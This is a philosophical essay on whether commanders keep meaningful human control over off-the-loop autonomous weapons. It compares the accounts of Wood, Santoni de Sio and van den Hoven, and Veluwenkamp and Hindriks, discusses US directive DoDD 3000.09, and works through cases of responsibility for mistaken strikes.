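Someone who launches an off-the-loop system has no way to intervene afterwards, unlike a supervisor who misjudges a warning but could have pressed a button. The person who launches it is more like the teacher who set her class a task and left for the dentist. Some weapons select and attack targets without further human input, so armies need to know whether the person who launches one has any control over what happens next.

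In 2013, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Wood (2026) objects that this demand, read strictly, would ban every off-the-loop weapon, including missile defences that Wood considers unobjectionable. It might even ban a bomb that scatters smaller ones, since nobody can foresee exactly what each of them will hit. Wood argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that they cannot call back.

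### Limits set before launch

Wood first argues that autonomous weapons execute processes rather than make decisions, and that people choose those processes and the conditions in which they run. The simplest limits on a weapon are physical. A weapon carrying a single grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one that switches itself off after an hour can't attack anything the next day.

People can also limit where and when they use a weapon. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It reliably distinguishes tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or tractors. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are asleep but tanks are still deployed.

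The commander also sets the targeting parameters, the rules by which the weapon picks out a target. She can require several sensors to agree, raise the confidence the weapon needs before it attacks, or load a list of markings that identify what it must not strike. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, she might switch off the vibration sensor, because otherwise the weapon might never attack. Wood borrows from Sean Welsh a distinction between the *policy loop*, in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop.

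Wood argues that these limits amount to control only if the person who sets them is competent. She must know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to set limits that make a difference. Wood also assumes that the weapon doesn't keep learning after launch and that the people using it are trying to obey the law. Under these conditions, he says, the weapon extends its user's will, much as a grenade extends a soldier's.

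### The thermostat and the arrow

Wood uses the thermostat in his office as an everyday example. In the simplest version, he sets it to 72°F (22°C), and it runs the heating and air conditioning to keep the room at that temperature. He then imagines a more sophisticated thermostat that estimates how warm he feels and learns to adjust for his clothes and the sun through the window. Wood thinks this thermostat would still be under his meaningful control even if he could change the settings only early in the morning.

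In the morning, Wood has control over the afternoon's temperature, since he can choose any setting he likes. By noon he has lost that control, because Lewis's formula for dispositions concerns what would happen if the trigger came at a particular time, and if Wood tried to reset the thermostat at noon, nothing would happen.

A person's influence can outlast their control. A dead woman's will determines who gets her house, but nobody would say that she is in control of the house, even if she drafted the will with great care. So the fact that the morning's setting is still influencing the room does not show that he has occurrent control at noon instead, though a causal theorist might say it does.

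An arrow in flight is a similar case. The archer controls the shot while she draws, aims and chooses when to release. If the arrow then hits the target, hitting it is something she did, and on Shepherd's account she presumably exercised control in doing it. But she exercised that control before the release. Once the arrow is in flight, her skill lets her predict where it will go but not change its course, even if a dog runs in front of the target.

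An autonomous weapon, unlike an arrow, can follow a moving target. But the archer has picked out the thing she wants to hit, whereas the commander has only described it. Wood answers that if a combatant wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14, each attack on one of them carries out that wish. This holds only if the description fits everything the combatant would want to hit and nothing else. If one of the vehicles is carrying prisoners from the combatant's own side, the weapon will attack it as instructed, even though nobody wanted it to.

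Wood himself writes that such systems may be "utterly outside of human control" during a deployment. His argument therefore supports the claim that the commander exercised control earlier, when she set the limits and could foresee their results. It would be misleading to say she is in control of the weapon during its flight, because a listener would take this to mean she could call it off.

She has lost the ability to respond to news. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any hour of something, such as a ceasefire, that would make her want to stop the attack. The chance of this happening during a mission is 1% if the mission lasts an hour, about 21% if it lasts a day, and about 82% if it lasts a week. Shorter missions therefore make a stop button less necessary, and Wood agrees that responsible use requires narrow limits of time and place. The same reasoning counts against one of his examples of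 an acceptable weapon, the anti-tank mine, which may lie in the ground for years unless it disarms itself.

Wood also considers someone who fires blindly into the air. He says this person has control over the gun and uses it negligently, but has no control over exactly where the bullets land. That seems right, but people who demand control over weapons are mostly worried about who gets hit, and by Shepherd's measure the shooter has almost no control over that.

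### Extending and offloading one's will

Wood thinks a person in the loop can have less control than a commander has over an off-the-loop weapon. His example is software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. Officers still choose every strike, but they see the recommendation before forming their own view, and people tend to trust automated advice and look for evidence that confirms it. If the officers simply defer to the software, Wood says, they *offload* their will onto it and don't meaningfully control anything. By contrast, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has to think beforehand about the targets, the bystanders and what could go wrong.

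Wood presents this distinction as only a first sketch, and it depends more on the users than on the machines. He accepts that good design and training can help officers use such software to improve their own judgment. But a commander who leaves the targeting parameters at the manufacturer's defaults, because she assumes the engineers know best, has offloaded her will as thoroughly as an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen. So we can't conclude that off-the-loop weapons as a class extend their users' will without knowing how carefully each commander thought about the settings.

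### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a more demanding account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They take Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, in which a person acts from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons, and extend it to people and machines working together.

A system meets their *tracking* condition if its behaviour varies with the relevant human moral reasons and with the facts that bear on them. They adapt the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On that theory, someone who knows that there are children at a site would believe it if there were children there, and would not believe it if there were none. Similarly, a weapon tracks the reason not to kill children only if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would not fire when children were present.

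Good results don't prove that a system is tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. An anti-tank weapon could have a similar fault if engineers tested it only in places where every heavy vehicle was a tank.

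The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This condition can fail even when everybody means well. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders may accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody has trained them properly. Then no single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility.

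Neither condition requires anyone to be acting or standing by. Tracking depends on what the system would do if the reasons or the facts were different. A shuttle that would stop for any pedestrian can meet the tracking condition on an empty road with nobody in the control room. In Frankfurt's terms, a mechanism rather than a person is ready to correct the shuttle's course. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and say that being in control doesn't require anyone to be directly controlling the system from close by.

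They also let engineers meet the tracking condition by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself. Keeping an anti-tank weapon away from farms is a similar measure. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports that other writers call such a policy "boxed autonomy", because a person confines the system to a box in which it may operate.

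When humans are off the loop, though, a system can respond only to changes it can detect. If a ceasefire begins while the weapon is in the air, the commander has a decisive reason to call off the attack, but the weapon will continue. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded in 2018 that the robots of the time could not track the reasoning that international law requires, such as reasoning about whether an attack is proportionate, but they left open whether later weapons could.

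Tracing raises a different doubt, because philosophers usually appeal to it to explain how people can be responsible for something they no longer control. A driver who is too drunk to steer is to blame for a crash because he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive, but he didn't have the car under control when it crashed. So tracing a harm to a commander's earlier choice shows that she may be responsible, but not that she had control when the harm happened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reply that the drunk driver fails their other condition, tracking, since his driving doesn't respond properly to reasons. Their account of control therefore depends heavily on whether tracking is a good test.

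### Must a controlled system track reasons?

Wood thinks it is not. In his example, a colleague whose illness makes cold rooms risky comes to his office for a meeting. Wood is wearing a thick sweater, so the clever thermostat cools the room. He has a moral reason to keep the room warm, but the thermostat doesn't respond to that reason. Wood says the thermostat is still under his control, and that he has simply failed in a duty, perhaps because he forgot. He adds that no rule of international law requires weapons to track reasons either.

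The 2018 article provides a reply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the relevant reasons depend on the setting. A driverless car, for example, doesn't have to be able to follow the laws of war, and an office thermostat may only have to track how warm its owner wants to be. A system may also track the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of its user's. They also hold that a weapon can meet the tracking condition in a deliberate and unlawful attack, because it responds to the commander's reasons, however bad those are. By that standard, a thermostat that does what a forgetful man set it to do easily meets the condition.

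This reply makes the condition rather easy to meet. If we may choose the relevant reasons after seeing what a system did, we can always choose ones it tracked. Tracking is a real test only if someone specifies beforehand which reasons the system must respond to and whose reasons they are.

Even then, we would need to know what a reason is. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes two kinds. A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If it is not going to rain, Alida has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

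Several writers on meaningful human control had treated reasons as intentions or plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that an account based on theories like Fischer and Ravizza's can't treat reasons this way. On those theories, a drug addict who readily acts on her cravings still lacks control, because she can't act on the facts that count against taking the drug.

If Veluwenkamp is right, Wood's objection becomes stronger. The colleague's illness is a reason for a warm room whether or not Wood remembers it, so the thermostat fails to track a normative reason. The unlawful attack is also a problem, because although the commander had motives for it, it is hard to see how a weapon that served those motives was responding to what she had good reason to do.

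Veluwenkamp also finds a conflict with some well-known moral theories. A reason is *agent-relative* if it refers to the person who has it, as when a man should visit a woman because she is his mother. It is *agent-neutral* if it doesn't, as when he should visit her because the visit would produce happiness. Classical utilitarians, who think people should always do whatever produces the most happiness, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. On their view, a shuttle's operator and designer have the same moral reasons, so if the shuttle causes harm, we can't find out which of them is responsible by asking whose reasons it was tracking.

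A defender of tracking could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would mean rejecting a widely held family of moral theories. Or she could go back to motivating reasons, but the account would lose its support from theories of individual responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers to keep tracking as a requirement on how systems behave, and to let tracing alone determine who is in control and responsible. But the drunk driver is a problem for this proposal, because we can trace the crash to him even though he was not in control.

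One could also reply that two people may share a reason and still have different jobs. Everyone has reason to want the shuttle's brakes to work, but only the mechanic was supposed to check them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly say that responsibility depends partly on a person's recognized duties. We could then decide whom to blame without settling any dispute about reasons. But we would be relying on the mechanic's job rather than on the reasons that the shuttle tracked, so Veluwenkamp's main point would stand.

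### Control gaps

Much of this debate began with the fear of what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that we could not properly hold the programmers, the commander or the machine responsible, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

Johannes Himmelreich replied in 2019 that the argument rests on the false assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He also defended the more general idea that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. A commander can at least prevent the weapon from killing anyone by not launching it. This is real control, but she has it only until the launch. It is also crude if she can't tell which launches will go wrong, since she can avoid the bad ones only by giving up the good ones too.

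Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps can't exist. A gap would require blame to be fitting when there was nobody to blame. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. This argument depends on their use of the word "fitting". Someone who fears responsibility gaps could avoid the word and say only that a machine has done something terrible and nobody is to blame for it.

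They reply that some terrible events are simply accidents. They also criticize Himmelreich for defining a responsibility gap partly by whether a human who did the same thing would be responsible. If a machine can't respond to moral reasons, they say, a young child is a better comparison, and we don't blame young children.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more concerned with what they call a *control gap*. An agent has one when its causal control falls short of the moral control it ought to have, or at least emulate. They use "moral control" to mean the ability to recognize moral reasons and act on them, which Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control. A machine without this ability can still emulate it by behaving as if it had it. A shuttle, for example, doesn't have to understand why running people over is wrong, so long as it reliably stops for them.

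How much moral control an agent needs depends on the risk it poses to others. A drunk driver has a control gap even on nights when he gets home without hitting anyone, because he exposes people to an unacceptable risk. Like fragility, a control gap can exist for years without showing itself. A sober driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes need not have a control gap. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines, because people may forgive flaws that are part of being human.

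Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that people can close a gap by improving control, either by making the machine a moral agent or by giving its operators meaningful control over it. People can also reduce the risk, and with it the amount of control the machine needs, by building safety barriers or restricting where the machine operates. For example, they can keep drones away from built-up areas. Wood would count that restriction as a way of controlling the drone. Residents are equally safe on either description, but only Wood's might suggest that somebody is in control of the drone while it flies.

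### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must verify a weapon's hardware and software and test it under realistic conditions, and the department must establish training, doctrine and procedures for its use. According to Wood, the directive also requires weapons that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on their status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive does not cover mines.

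A summary by the Department of Defense adds that the people who authorize, direct or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Some weapons need an additional senior review before formal development and again before the armed forces field them (ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

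An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The article recommends talking less about humans in the loop and more about the judgment people use in authorizing force before they deploy a weapon. This is close to Wood's policy loop. Under the directive, "appropriate" judgment can apparently end at launch, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for people who can intervene while a system is running.

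These requirements are from the January 2023 version. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill with a similar standard the same month. Under the bill, weapons would have to enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Responsibility is not the same as control, however, because a commander could accept full responsibility for a weapon she had no means of stopping.

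### Who answers for the bulldozer

Suppose Wood's anti-tank weapon destroys a bulldozer and kills the driver. If someone had been watching with a working abort switch, she would have to answer for not using it, like the driving instructor who doesn't brake. When the weapon is off the loop, no one is in that position, so we have to look at what people did before the launch.

In the easiest case, the commander knew that the weapon confuses bulldozers with tanks, and sent it past a building site in the middle of the day. Wood, Himmelreich, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could all hold her responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could agree, but would call her blame indirect, because she exposed the driver to an excessive risk and the weapon carried out the attack.

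The accounts differ when only the engineers knew about the fault and the commander overestimated the weapon because of poor training. Wood requires competence, so on his account she lacked meaningful control. She may still be at fault if she should have asked more questions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think there is arguably a responsibility gap here, because nobody meets the tracing condition. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would look for whoever should have closed the control gap, perhaps the engineers who kept quiet or the officials who approved the training.

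Their answer seems better, since people who failed to pass on a warning don't escape blame just because someone else was supposed to act on it. But it may be hard to find out who they were. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp 2025) treats this difficulty as a separate problem from a bad distribution of control.

In the hardest case, everyone was careful, but the weapon still struck a farmer. The commander had sent it at night, well away from any building site, and the farmer had borrowed a bulldozer to pull a cow out of a ditch. Wood would say that the weapon was under meaningful control and that the farmer was unlucky, like a civilian in a building whose presence a soldier could not have known about. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call it a blameless accident, provided the risk was acceptable. The farmer's family could still demand an explanation, and only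 someone who understood the weapon and its limits could give them one.
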